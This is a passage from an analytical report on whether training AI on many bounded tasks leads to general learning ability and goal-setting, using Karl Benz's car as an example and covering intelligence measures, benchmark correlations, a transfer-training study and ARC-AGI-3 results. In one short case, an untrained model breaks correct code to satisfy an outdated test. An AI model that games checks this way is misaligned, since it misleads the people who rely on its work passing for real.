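At any moment he is working on a well-structured problem, although the design as a whole never becomes one. But a late change can break a requirement that he met weeks ago and has since forgotten. The result also depends on the order of work, so an architect who starts with the façade ends up with a different house from one who starts with the rooms.

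Much of Benz's work fits this description. He worked on a lighter engine, a cooler that needed less water and a stronger wheel, and he had to return to the engine because of the wooden wheels, as Simon's account would predict. Simon concluded that for such work AI mainly needed a very large memory and a way to retrieve the right item at the right time, not a new kind of process.

If Simon is right, driving a car and building one differ largely in degree, and a system would get from one to the other with more knowledge and more of the same problem solving. His scheme also includes a mechanism, separate from the problem solver, that detects when a fact has become relevant and changes the problem. A system without this mechanism could not acquire it by practicing fixed problems, but Simon thought that chess programs from the 1950s already had a simple form of it.

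Critics had objected that the hard part is structuring a problem, which happens before any program starts. Simon and his colleague Allen Newell replied that, if so, only the first of several similar tasks would be a problem at all, since its structure would carry over to the others. Their reply shows that solving a structured problem is hard too. But it doesn't answer the objection well in Benz's case, because his car was the first of its series, and some later car makers copied his structure.

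The bigger limitation is that Simon's examples begin after someone has chosen a goal. A client has already asked for a house, just as a passenger has already entered an address. His argument covers how a rough aim becomes a finished design, but it doesn't explain why anyone would want a house or a car.

Some problems may never settle down in the way he describes. Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, called the problems of social policy "wicked", because nobody can describe them definitively and people with different values disagree about what would count as good. Whether Mannheim should have had cars in its streets was perhaps a wicked problem, unlike whether Benz's engine ran, but Benz didn't have to solve it to sell his cars.

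### Finding the problem

Psychologists study what Simon leaves out under the name *problem finding*. In 1964 Jacob Getzels and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi invited 31 students from the School of the Art Institute of Chicago into a studio, one at a time. Each student had an hour to choose some of 27 objects, including grapes, a gearshift and a glass prism, arrange them on an empty table and draw them.

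About half the students chose quickly, sketched an outline and spent the rest of the hour finishing it. The others, the explorers, kept handling objects, rearranging them and starting again, some for as long as 50 minutes. According to Sawyer, in *The 1960s Art School Experiment That Redefined Creativity*, art experts judged the explorers' drawings more original and more attractive. The researchers traced 27 of the students five years after graduation and found that the explorers had been much more successful as artists. Eight of the 11 who had explored least had given up art completely.

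Sawyer was a student of Csikszentmihalyi's, but more than one small study supports the link between problem finding and creativity. *Problem finding in art*, from HKU, the arts university in Utrecht, mentions a 1985 replication with middle-school writers. *Problem Finding and Creativity* (Abdulla, Paek and colleagues, 2018) pooled 40 studies with 6,649 participants and found a positive correlation.

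Csikszentmihalyi went further and wrote that the ability to formulate problems "seems to be a faculty of a different order", which would make it different in kind from the ability to solve them. The experiment can't establish this. Students who cared more about art may have both explored longer and stayed in the profession. Nobody trained the quick students in problem solving to see whether they began to explore.

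The task was also closer to a bounded one than its name suggests. The researchers had already decided that students would draw some of these objects in an hour. A student could find a problem within that assignment but could not decide to make a sculpture instead. The study therefore offers some evidence about how people turn a loose aim into a specific one, but little about how they come to have the aim.

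### Three ways to have a new idea

Inventing a missing part seems like the step most likely to need a special ability. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguished three ways of inventing things in *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009).

*Combinational* creativity means joining familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as William Harvey did when he described the heart as a pump. *Exploratory* creativity means searching within an accepted style or theory for things nobody has tried. *Transformational* creativity means changing one of the rules to allow ideas that were impossible before. Chemists had assumed that carbon atoms in organic molecules form strings, for example, until Friedrich von Kekulé suggested that benzene is a ring.

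Benz's car involved plenty of combination and exploration. It combined bicycle wheels, a gas engine and the differential from a steam carriage. Making a four-stroke engine four times lighter was exploration, since Otto's basic cycle stayed the same. The best candidate for transformation is Benz's decision to stop treating a motor vehicle as a carriage with something in place of the horse, though that change of rule seems fairly modest given what came of it.

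Boden herself says there is no sharp line between exploring a style and transforming it, because even a trivial change of rule makes something new possible. She adds that most of what professional scientists and artists do is exploration. This weakens the case for a difference in kind at this step, since a person can do much of the work of developing a new machine without going beyond ordinary skilled work.

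She thought combination was the hardest of the three for computers, because they lacked the huge store of associations that an adult picks up over a lifetime. Language models now have such a store from their training text, but this doesn't guarantee that they pick out the combinations worth pursuing.

Boden also separates ideas that are new to the person who has them from those that are new in history. Benz patented his pivot steering in 1893, 77 years after someone in Munich had invented such a system. Benz didn't know that and had to work on the problem himself, so the distinction hardly mattered for him, though it matters a lot to anyone who asks how much of the car came from him.

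### Nobody builds a modern car alone

The strongest objection to this story of Benz and his wife is that no individual has the ability to decide on a car and build one. The Deutsches Museum says that something as complex as a car could not have been the invention of a single person, and that technology was ready for it only late in the nineteenth century. Benz used Otto's engine cycle and a bicycle maker's rims, and he had studied for four years at the Karlsruhe polytechnic. According to Thümmel (1986), in *Carl Benz und die Technische Hochschule Karlsruhe*, Ferdinand Redtenbacher, the founder of scientific mechanical engineering in Germany, had made the school a leading institution.

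The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* that humans do so well mainly because each generation inherits tools and know-how that no one could work out alone, and adds a little. European explorers, though intelligent, have starved in places where local people lived comfortably, because the explorers lacked the local knowledge. In *Why Information Grows*, the physicist César Hidalgo looks at how people divide this knowledge up. He calls the most that one person can hold a "personbyte". A product that requires more knowledge than that needs a team, and one that requires more than a firm can hold, such as a modern car, needs a network of firms.

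Simon quotes an account from the 1920s of how the British navy designed a battleship. The First Sea Lord and his staff specified the speed, armour and guns they wanted. Naval constructors drew up a rough scheme and then called in the experts on engines, guns, torpedoes and wireless, until about fourteen departments had taken part. Where their demands clashed, they met and compromised. Each expert had a fairly well-structured job, though none of the people involved could have designed the ship alone.

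The society around Benz supplied most of the knowledge behind his car. If he had given up in 1884, Germany would probably still have had cars within a few years, since Gottlieb Daimler and Wilhelm Maybach created their own vehicle engine at about the same time.

Knowledge that exists somewhere in a society doesn't help a project until someone working on the project finds it. A steering system for four-wheeled vehicles had existed since 1816, but Benz still built a car with three wheels. Many other engineers had similar training and could have bought the same rims, but very few built cars. A society may produce so many projects because many of its people each want to try something different, and most of these attempts can fail without much harm to the rest. But each attempt still needs someone to choose it and stick with it.

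The objection changes what a fair comparison with AI would look like. No human being can build a car alone, though people sometimes compare a lone program with one who supposedly can. A system that could order parts, read the patents and hire a blacksmith would be in a position more like Benz's, and some of the apparent difference in kind between humans and AI would turn out to be a difference in access to such resources.

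It also suggests that a group of narrow experts can carry out a project that none could manage alone, which is close to what Drexler proposes for AI. The further component would then be an organisation that sets the requirements and settles clashes between the experts. Better gunnery experts would have designed better guns, but someone still had to order the battleship. By the definition used here, the organisation still makes a difference in kind, although people could fill that role themselves.

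## Whether training on many tasks produces the ability to learn new ones

Benz had built engines but never a car, so he had to learn much of the job while doing it. The second step of the scaling claim is that systems that master enough bounded tasks also become able to learn new ones. To test this, we need to measure how well a system learns separately from how much it can already do.

### Two formal definitions

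Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In their model, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent acts, and the environment sends back an observation and a *reward*, a number that indicates how well things are going. The agent's overall score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

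The symbols mean the following:

- π is the agent, a rule that picks the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is one environment, such as a game of chess. E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it, while a long random string has high complexity.
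- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of 1/1,048,576, so the simpler one counts 1,024 times as much. Legg and Hutter defend this weighting with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next. An agent that expects simple patterns will do better under their measure.

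Nobody tells the agent which environment it is in, so it has to learn from what happens, and a fixed routine will fail in most environments. Deep Blue scores close to zero because it can only play chess, which is a single, fairly complicated environment. Legg and Hutter compare it with a crude learner that records which actions brought reward after which observations and repeats the best one 90% of the time. This learner would lose every chess game, but it scores higher than Deep Blue because it can exploit simple regularities almost anywhere.

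No program can compute K for every environment, so nobody can work out an agent's exact score. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) traces this to the halting problem, the fact that no program can tell for every other program whether it will ever stop. The paper suggests instead a weighting that favours environments a computer can simulate quickly.

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. He argues that developers can raise a system's skill at a known task by building in knowledge or supplying more training data, without necessarily making it better at learning anything else. His example is a large lookup table that stores situations with the right response to each. For a new situation, it uses the response to the most similar one stored. With unlimited data, the table could play any video game well, but it would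 have to start again for the next game.

In rough form, his measure is

intelligence ≈ skill gained on unfamiliar tasks ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

A system also gets more credit the more the tasks differ from what it has practised. OpenAI Five, a program that beat top human players at the video game Dota 2, does badly on this measure. It trained on 45,000 years of play in a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100. When OpenAI let the public play against it, ordinary players found within days how to beat it reliably.

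*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, expresses doubt that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning. That seems right, and Chollet does not claim to have the one true definition. But efficient learning is close to what this report calls generality, so his measure suits the question here even if it leaves out other parts of intelligence.

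Neither definition covers goal-setting. Legg and Hutter's definition has the environment supply the goal through the reward, and Chollet writes that he does not try to model why a system should pursue its goal. A system could therefore score very well on either measure without deciding that something was worth doing.

### Why a longer list of tasks can mislead

The number of tasks a learner has mastered can be a misleading guide to how well they will handle new ones. Suppose Alice and Beth are learning to get around a new town. Alice memorises one route per lesson, while Beth studies the map, which takes her 20 lessons to learn but then lets her drive to any address. After ten lessons, Alice can reach ten places and Beth perhaps none. After 20 lessons, Alice can reach 20 places and Beth can reach every address in town, but an examiner who tests only the 20 addresses on Alice's list will give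 them the same mark.

The examiner could tell them apart by naming an address that neither has practised, or by closing a road. On the If Anyone Builds It site, Yudkowsky and Soares recommend judging generality by how much something learns rather than how much it knows. Chollet's ARC puzzles and their interactive successor, ARC-AGI-3, are attempts at such an exam.

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, prefer to drop the word "intelligence" and define generality as average performance over a whole distribution of tasks:

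generality of model M = average of f(M, t) over tasks t drawn from Q

Here f(M, t) is the model's score on task t, from 0 to 1, and Q is how likely each task is to come up. This is much easier to estimate than the other two measures, because researchers can average the scores on a sample of tasks. Dhar and colleagues add that the mean is not enough, because one system may fail only on the hardest tasks while another with the same mean fails on trivial ones. But their definition still doesn't measure how efficiently a system learns. Under it, if Alice had taken enough lessons to cover the whole town, she would be as general as Beth and would fall behind only when a new street was built.

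### The case for a break

In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Melanie Mitchell doubts that narrow and general intelligence lie on one continuum. She gives examples of people assuming that they do, describing Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing system Watson and OpenAI's GPT-3 in turn as steps towards general AI. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this assumption the *first-step fallacy*, a term he took from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. People who hold it believe that researchers have been moving along a line with AI at its end, so any improvement, however trivial, counts as progress. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, said this was like claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

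The comparison to climbing a tree to reach the moon is persuasive because we know that trees stop far short of the moon, but we don't know how far training on tasks can go. Dreyfus and Mitchell are right that an impressive result in one area doesn't show that general AI is any closer, but narrow and general AI could still lie on a continuum. GPT-3, the most recent of Mitchell's three examples, led to models that can do far more than it could.

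Chollet also explains why the assumption has failed in the past. In the 1970s, Allen Newell expected that a program would need planning, memory and several kinds of learning to play chess well, because people do. The champion program that engineers eventually built needed little of this. Once people fix an objective, engineers and training algorithms alike find solutions that use whatever shortcuts the objective allows. A machine's skill at chess may therefore be evidence only of a good shortcut, even though the same skill in a person is evidence of wider abilities.

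The most recent version of the argument comes from Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, an independent monograph. Kriuk accepts that larger models can do more, but says that scale only turns narrow intelligence into "broader narrow intelligence". He thinks a system needs three properties to get from narrow to general:

- **Coverage.** The system handles a wide variety of tasks, including some it never trained for. Kriuk says scale has been a triumph here.
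- **Autonomy of adaptation.** It adapts to a new task without a person redesigning or retuning it. He sees partial progress, because people still write the prompts, choose the settings for further training and decide which documents to supply.
- **Structural adaptation.** It changes its own structure to suit the problem. He sees almost no progress, since a large language model that faces a problem better suited to a decision tree (a simple chain of yes-or-no questions) remains a large language model.

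His second point has some force. If an engineer spends a week finding the right prompt, the engineer has done part of the learning. But this point is about how people used these systems, and an agent that reads the documentation, tries something and corrects itself needs less of the engineer's help.

The third point is much weaker. A human brain does not turn into a decision tree either. A person who needs one draws it on paper, and a language model with access to a computer can write one as a program and run it. Under Kriuk's definition of adaptive intelligence, people must set none of the system's settings, and he admits that no such system exists. Human learning also depends on settings that evolution fixed long ago, so this requirement doesn't seem to separate general intelligence from narrow intelligence.

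Bakshi (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *What General Intelligence Requires*. He draws 23 constraints on general intelligence from AI research, anthropology, law and economics, such as the need for symbols to connect to things in the world. He argues that progress on one constraint does not carry over to the others. But, as he acknowledges, we have only one example of general intelligence to study. This makes it hard to distinguish what any general intelligence needs from what humans happen to have, and a long list of human features could make almost any machine look incomplete.

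### The case for continuity

Chollet's point about shortcuts can also support the other side. A shortcut takes few resources when there is only one task, but separate shortcuts take more with every task added. Beth's map took 20 lessons, which would be wasted effort for someone with three errands but worthwhile for someone with a thousand. Similarly, a network of limited size that has to do many tasks may develop shared methods because it has no room for separate ones. This could explain why training on many tasks might produce real learning ability even though training on chess alone did not.

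Learning theory gives some support to the idea that training on many tasks helps a system learn new ones. Dhar and colleagues extend older results to show that, when a system trains on n tasks, the theoretical limit on the gap between its measured error and its error on new tasks shrinks by a factor of roughly √n. With 100 tasks, the limit would be about a tenth as large as with one. The result assumes that the new tasks come from the same distribution as the old ones, so it applies much less to a system's first task involving a car than to its next spreadsheet after a thousand others.

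Several systems have shown that one method or network can handle many tasks. People had to set up AlphaGo's method separately for each game, but in 2022 DeepMind's Gato used one set of network weights to play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. Gato had learned mostly by imitating examples of such tasks, so it was better evidence that one network can perform many tasks than that it can learn new ones.

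Language models provide stronger evidence. GPT-3 could often pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its 175 billion adjustable values. Given three sentences rewritten in an unusual style, for example, it could rewrite a fourth to match. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes how models trained to predict ordinary web text outperformed specialised systems on one language task after another, without being trained for each task separately.

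It isn't obvious how to score this on Chollet's measure. He counts the training procedure as the learner and the finished network as a skill it has produced. On that view, language models learn very inefficiently, since they need far more text than any person could read. If we count the network as the learner instead, it needs very little experience, only three examples, but it starts with an enormous amount of prior knowledge. It also loses what it picks up from the prompt when the conversation ends, unless the harness saves it. A long project like Benz's requires lasting memory, since he needed to remember in 1886 what had gone wrong in 1885.

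The evidence from prompts has another weakness. Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025), in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, argue that a test score mixes capacity with exposure. A model may fail because it lacks the ability or because its training data didn't cover the material, and it may succeed because the data contained the answers. We can usually find out what a person has studied, but the companies that train the largest models do not publish the full contents of their training data, so outsiders often can't tell whether a task was new to the model.

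### What correlated scores can show

Researchers have also looked for general ability in the pattern of test scores. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a common factor behind all of them, which he called *g*. To look for something similar in AI, researchers make a table with one row for each model and one column for each benchmark. *Principal component analysis* then finds the weighted sum of the columns that captures the most variation between models, called the first component. If it captures 100% of the variation, one number per model can reconstruct the whole table. If there are five benchmarks and they are uncorrelated, it should capture only about 20%.

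For human test batteries the figure is usually 40% to 60%. For language models it is often higher:

- Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found a general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variation, in data on 591 models and 12 benchmarks.
- *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) puts the first component at nearly 80% for models that had only been through pretraining.
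- *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor that accounts for 75%, for 156 models and ten popular benchmarks.
- Epoch AI found a first component of about half in the data behind its index of 39 benchmarks.
- *CogBattery* (2026), which gave 54 models a set of cognitive tasks that psychologists also give to people, has a first component of only 39%.

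The figure depends on which tests are in the table. Popular benchmarks overlap a good deal, and *CogBattery* suggests that models look less uniform on other kinds of test. An earlier study of 29 models on 27 tasks, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), found three factors instead of one.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, asked whether the general factor has changed over time. He collected scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to the models of late 2025. More than half the cells in his table are empty, because companies stop reporting scores on old benchmarks and early models were never tested on the new ones. His comparison over time therefore uses only four tests, covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and short programs.

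| Release period | Models with all four scores | Share held by the first component |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

The drop from 92% to 64% rests on only four models in the last period, too few for any statistical test, and Krakauer calls it descriptive. He has better evidence for a smaller drop. When he added a fifth benchmark of very hard science questions, the share fell from 92% in the second period to 77% in the third, with seven models in each. When he pooled 19 models from all periods, the share was 90%, but it also fell to 77% once he removed the effect of general improvement over time.

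In his view, the general factor peaked while every company followed the same recipe of larger networks and more data. It weakened as some companies turned to models that reason at length before answering, use tools or are tuned for programming. That may be right, but seven models per period is a very small sample. Some benchmarks were also nearing their ceiling. When most models score above 90%, chance accounts for more of the remaining differences between them, and the correlations can fall even if the models are no more specialised than before. No second factor passed his significance tests.

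Scores rose throughout, so the smaller first component doesn't mean that the models became less capable. A company that makes a good all-round model even better at mathematics will reduce the correlation without making the model worse at anything.

A large first component also doesn't show that there is one underlying ability. Chollet makes a comparison with physical fitness. People who run fast also tend to swim and jump well, so fitness tests would have a general factor too, but a very fit person still couldn't survive on Venus. The factor describes how people differ on things that people can do. In *CogBattery*, a model's score on the first component correlates strongly with its number of adjustable values (r = 0.80), as we'd expect if larger models are better at nearly all the tasks tested. This supports the first step of the scaling claim, that bigger systems master more tasks. It can't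 establish the second step, that mastering many tasks produces the ability to learn new ones, because models that had only learned more separate tasks would produce the same correlation.

Epoch AI describes two explanations that would fit the same scores. In a "deep" world, one ability underlies success at all sorts of tasks, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers pay for each one. Epoch AI also found a weak second component on which Anthropic's Claude models scored high. These models were good at long computer tasks and relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic had focused on programming agents, and that didn't seem to help much with mathematics. Epoch AI counts this as slight evidence for the contingent world, which seems right because the component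 was only borderline significant.

The difference between the two worlds matters a lot to someone who wants an AI system to start a project like Benz's. In the contingent world, developers can keep adding skills as long as they know which ones to pay for, but nobody could have bought training data for motor-car repair in 1880, before Benz had built his car.

Correlations between scores don't show how easily a model would learn an unfamiliar task. Researchers can get more direct evidence by training a model on one task and measuring how its performance on another changes.

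### From office work to software

In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (August 2026), Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues further trained an open model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, on 363 long office tasks. These involved spreadsheets, calendars, web research, slides and files, often several at once. None involved software engineering. A successful attempt typically took 30 to 40 rounds of tool use.

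The training had two stages:

1. The model first learned to imitate 3,000 successful attempts by a different model, Kimi K2.6. Without this warm-up, it finished so few tasks that it would have had little success to learn from.
2. It then went through reinforcement learning. It made eight attempts at each task, a program checked the final files and settings against a list of criteria, and the reward was the fraction of criteria met.

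The researchers tested the model before and after on office tasks it had not seen and on three outside benchmarks.

| Test | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 held-out office tasks | 10.0% | 27.5% | +17.5 |
| Toolathlon (long tasks with many tools) | 22.2% | 31.8% | +9.6 |
| BFCL-V4 (calling software functions correctly) | 55.7% | 59.2% | +3.5 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (fixing problems in real software) | 20.5% | 26.3% | +5.8 |

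The gain in software was about a third of the gain in office work. It still meant roughly 40 more problems solved on a test of 731, even though the training included no programming tasks.

Ritchie and colleagues think a way of working carried over, which they describe as four habits: choosing a sensible next step, keeping track of what is true, holding on to the overall requirements and checking the result. In one office task, the model had to plan a student's courses using only second-year ones. Before training, it correctly ruled out a first-year statistics course, then put it back while fixing an overloaded semester. After training, it kept to the rule. In a software task, the untrained version wrote correct code and then broke it to satisfy an outdated test, while the trained version recognised that the test was outdated.

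The researchers chose these cases from tasks that only the trained version solved, so the cases illustrate the change but don't show how common it was. The figures for all 731 software problems show a similar change. After training, the model ran a formal test in 73.3% of attempts, up from 37.5%. It also reread less material, and its solutions added an average of 112 lines of code, down from 416.

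This is better evidence for continuity than any correlation between scores, because the researchers changed the training and saw a result in another field. But it is one model and one training run, and three things make it hard to say how much the office tasks themselves contributed:

- The warm-up used attempts by another model. Kimi K2.6 may have picked up its working habits from programming, and the trained model could have copied them along with the office work. The study compares the model only before and after both stages, so we can't separate the two.
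- There was no comparison with the same amount of training on software or on short office tasks. The researchers say themselves that they haven't shown which feature of the tasks caused the transfer.
- The researchers work at Surge AI, which sells training data, so the company benefits if people believe that such data is widely useful.

Even if the whole effect is real, the model had learned to program during its earlier training, not from spreadsheets, and could already solve a fifth of the test. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that practice on office work made it use this knowledge more reliably. That falls between covering more old tasks and learning new ones. A trained engineer might similarly become more careful after a year in accounts. Such care would have helped Benz, but he also had to find out new things about light engines.

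Other cited studies bear more directly on variety. In several of them, models got better at following unfamiliar instructions as the number of different training tasks grew, and this mattered more than the number of examples of each task. A study of reinforcement learning in games with automatically varied levels found something similar. We'd expect these results if training on many tasks pushes a system from learning routes towards learning a map. However, the unfamiliar tasks were usually of the same general type as the training tasks, so it remains unclear how far the ability extends beyond that type.

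### Work that a program cannot grade

In the office study, programs graded both the training tasks and the tests. Many decisions in a project, such as whether a car is worth having, can't be graded this way, and a builder who makes the wrong choice may not know for years.

There is reason to expect some benefit to carry over. Keeping the main requirement in mind helps whether or not anyone is scoring the work, and a person who has lost track of the facts will make poor judgements as well as errors in spreadsheets. The checking habit may transfer less well, because much of the improvement in software came with running more tests. Software engineering usually has a test to run, but other work may not. The habit the researchers call "goal formation" concerns only instrumental goals. The model derives its next step from a goal in the prompt, which is no evidence either way about whether it can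 set goals of its own.

A good experiment would give the same open assignment, such as planning a new product, to a model before and after training on graded tasks. Experienced people would judge the plans without knowing which version wrote each one. They would have to ignore length and polish, since training can easily improve those without improving the idea. Ideally, somebody would also carry out some of the plans.

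When open-ended work has no grader, developers can train a second model to score it. This may well improve the work, but it turns the assignment back into a bounded task, where success means a high score from the second model. Those scores are based on what people already know how to judge. A grader written in 1886 would probably have tested whether the engine ran and the wheels turned, as Karl Benz did in his yard, and it would have passed a car that could not reach Pforzheim without fuel bought from a pharmacist on the way.

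## Choosing a goal when none is given

Somebody had to want a motor car before anyone could write a test for one. Researchers have begun to study this first step in machines, but they use "goal-setting" for several different abilities, and a system can have one without the others.

### Five things people call setting a goal

| Ability | What the system starts with | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a subgoal | A goal that someone has supplied | A driverless taxi moves into the left lane before a turn |
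| Working out a hidden goal | A goal that someone has fixed but not revealed | A new mechanic in Benz's workshop looks at an odd three-wheeled frame and works out what it is for |
| Inventing a goal | No goal and no test of success | Benz learns to ride a bicycle and starts to imagine a carriage without horses |
| Judging a goal | Several possible goals and limited time | Benz decides that the car deserves the money his factory engines earn |
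| Revising a final goal | Something it already pursues for its own sake | Benz stops caring about cars and devotes himself to roses (he didn't) |

Guessing a hidden goal differs from inventing one in how the result can be checked. Anyone who knows the hidden goal can tell whether a guess about it is right. An invented goal can be dull or wasteful, but there is no correct answer to compare it with. Inventing a goal isn't always harder, since working out what a clever puzzle designer had in mind may take far more intelligence than thinking of something to draw.

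Inventing a goal is also hard to separate from choosing a subgoal. Benz wanted to travel in comfort before he thought of a car, so building one could count as a subgoal of that. By the same reasoning, almost everything people decide to do is a subgoal of something vague, such as having a good life. The important difference is how much the existing want narrows the choice. "Have a good life" rules out far less than "drive to this address", so the person still has to do most of the work of deciding what to do.

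### How engineers get machines to generate goals

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward comes from a task somebody has set. An *intrinsic reward* comes instead from something about the learner itself, such as how surprised it is. *Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026) lists work on such rewards going back to 1991.

The simplest form of artificial curiosity rewards a robot for errors in predicting what will happen next. Larger errors bring larger rewards, which pushes the robot towards things it doesn't yet understand. But some things are impossible to predict, so a robot rewarded this way could watch static on a television indefinitely.

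A better version rewards *learning progress*, which in its basic form is

learning progress = average error a while ago − average error recently

Suppose a robot in a workshop has tried four activities 200 times each. The figures are invented.

| Activity | Error in tries 1–100 | Error in tries 101–200 | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a wall | 2% | 2% | 0 points |
| Watching static | 95% | 95% | 0 points |
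| Rolling a ball | 40% | 25% | 15 points |
| Stacking blocks | 70% | 67% | 3 points |

The robot keeps rolling the ball until it can predict the ball well. Its error then stops falling, so it gets no more reward and moves on to the blocks, although nobody told it to learn about balls before blocks.

A robot can also give itself explicit goals to practise. Researchers call such agents *autotelic*, from the Greek for "self" and "goal", and Cloos and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of them by Cédric Colas and colleagues. A typical agent of this kind works in a loop:

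1. It picks a goal from those it can represent, such as having the block at the left edge of the table.
2. It tries to reach the goal.
3. It checks the result against the goal and rewards itself accordingly.
4. It learns from the attempt and picks another goal, often one at which it has been improving.

Failed attempts are useful too. If the robot aims for the left edge and drops the block in the middle, it has still learned something about how to get a block to the middle.

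However, the engineer still decides what can count as a goal. If goals are positions of a block on a table, the robot can aim for thousands of them but can never decide to sell the block. Language models loosen this restriction because they can state a goal in words. Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, gets its next task from a language model that its designers prompted to propose one, and it saves the programs that work as skills for later. Cloos and colleagues describe other recent systems that have language models invent training problems and then filter them, for example by how interesting they seem or by whether a program can check the answers. The filter restores much of the designers' control over goals, since the system keeps only those that meet somebody's standard.

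### Does a curiosity reward only hide the engineer's goal?

An engineer who rewards a robot for learning progress has chosen its ultimate goal, so one could say that rolling the ball is just a subgoal, like the taxi's lane change. Cloos and colleagues say something similar about earlier curious machines, which can behave in varied ways without a fixed task, although a signal that engineers designed still defines what counts as progress.

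An engineer sets the final goal for both the taxi and the curious robot, but can predict much less about what the robot will do. The passenger's address is enough to tell the engineer where the taxi is going, whereas an engineer who has written a reward for learning progress can't say what the robot will be doing next week, because that depends on what it has learned by then and what it finds in the room. The robot's particular goals depend on its history, though it chooses between them by the engineer's standard.

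The outside origin of a reward doesn't separate machines from people, because human drives similarly came from natural selection. If a goal weren't one's own whenever the drive behind it came from outside, then Benz's goal of building a car wouldn't have been his own either.

People also differ from the robot in having many drives, which conflict and cannot be traded off at a fixed rate. Benz wanted to build a car, but he also had a family to feed. A robot with a single reward has no such conflict. People can also turn against a drive, as they do when they fast for a cause, whereas the robot in the workshop has no way to evaluate whether balls are worth pursuing. Engineers could narrow both gaps by giving a machine several rewards and the ability to reason about them.

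If Benz had been guided by learning progress alone, he would have given up his failed dynamo ignition sooner, but he would also have left the engine once he understood it, just when the work of making it reliable began. That work was dull, but someone who wants a car has a reason to do it.

### ARC-AGI-3: finding a goal that somebody has hidden

The best-known test of goal-setting in AI is a set of puzzle games released in March 2026 by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the paper that introduces the games, describes goal-setting as the ability to identify "interesting or desirable future states" without explicit instructions.

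A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar conventions such as green for "go", and nobody explains the rules or what counts as winning. The first level is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

This tests the ability to work out a hidden goal. The designer of each game chose its ending, and a player gets no credit for thinking of a more interesting one. The instructions to the AI models include the sentence "Your goal is to win." Unlike Benz when he bought his friend's bicycle, a player therefore knows that a goal exists and that the evidence for it is somewhere on the screen.

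The score compares the number of actions an AI system takes with the number people needed when they first saw the same level:

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

Thinking is free, and only moves in the game count. The human figure is roughly the median among the people who completed the level. A system that beats it earns a small bonus, up to a limit. Later levels count for more, with weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in a game with five levels. Here is an invented example in which the system gets stuck on the fourth level:

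| Level | Weight | Human actions | AI actions | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 40 | 25% |
| 3 | 3 | 30 | 60 | 25% |
| 4 | 4 | 40 | Not completed | 0% |
| 5 | 5 | 50 | Not completed | 0% |

The game score is (1 × 100% + 2 × 25% + 3 × 25%) ÷ 15 = 15%. It would have been 40% if the system had matched human efficiency on all three levels. Squaring the ratio penalizes blind search. A system that needs five times as many actions as people gets only 4% for the level, and the official test stops it at that point.

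At the launch in March, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.40%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.20% and xAI's Grok 4.20 scored 0.10%. A system that matched people on the first level of every five-level game and completed no others would score 6.7%, so these models were mostly failing the introductory level.

The models' ability to play depended heavily on the software around them. In a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on its own and 97.1% with a harness from Duke University, which let the model write programs to look up and process its earlier moves. In another game, it scored 0.0% with or without the harness. *ARC-AGI-3* treats these results as evidence that a harness designed around a few known games doesn't produce general ability. They are also evidence that the model could sometimes find the goal when it had help managing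 what it had seen.

### GPT-6 Astra and what its score means

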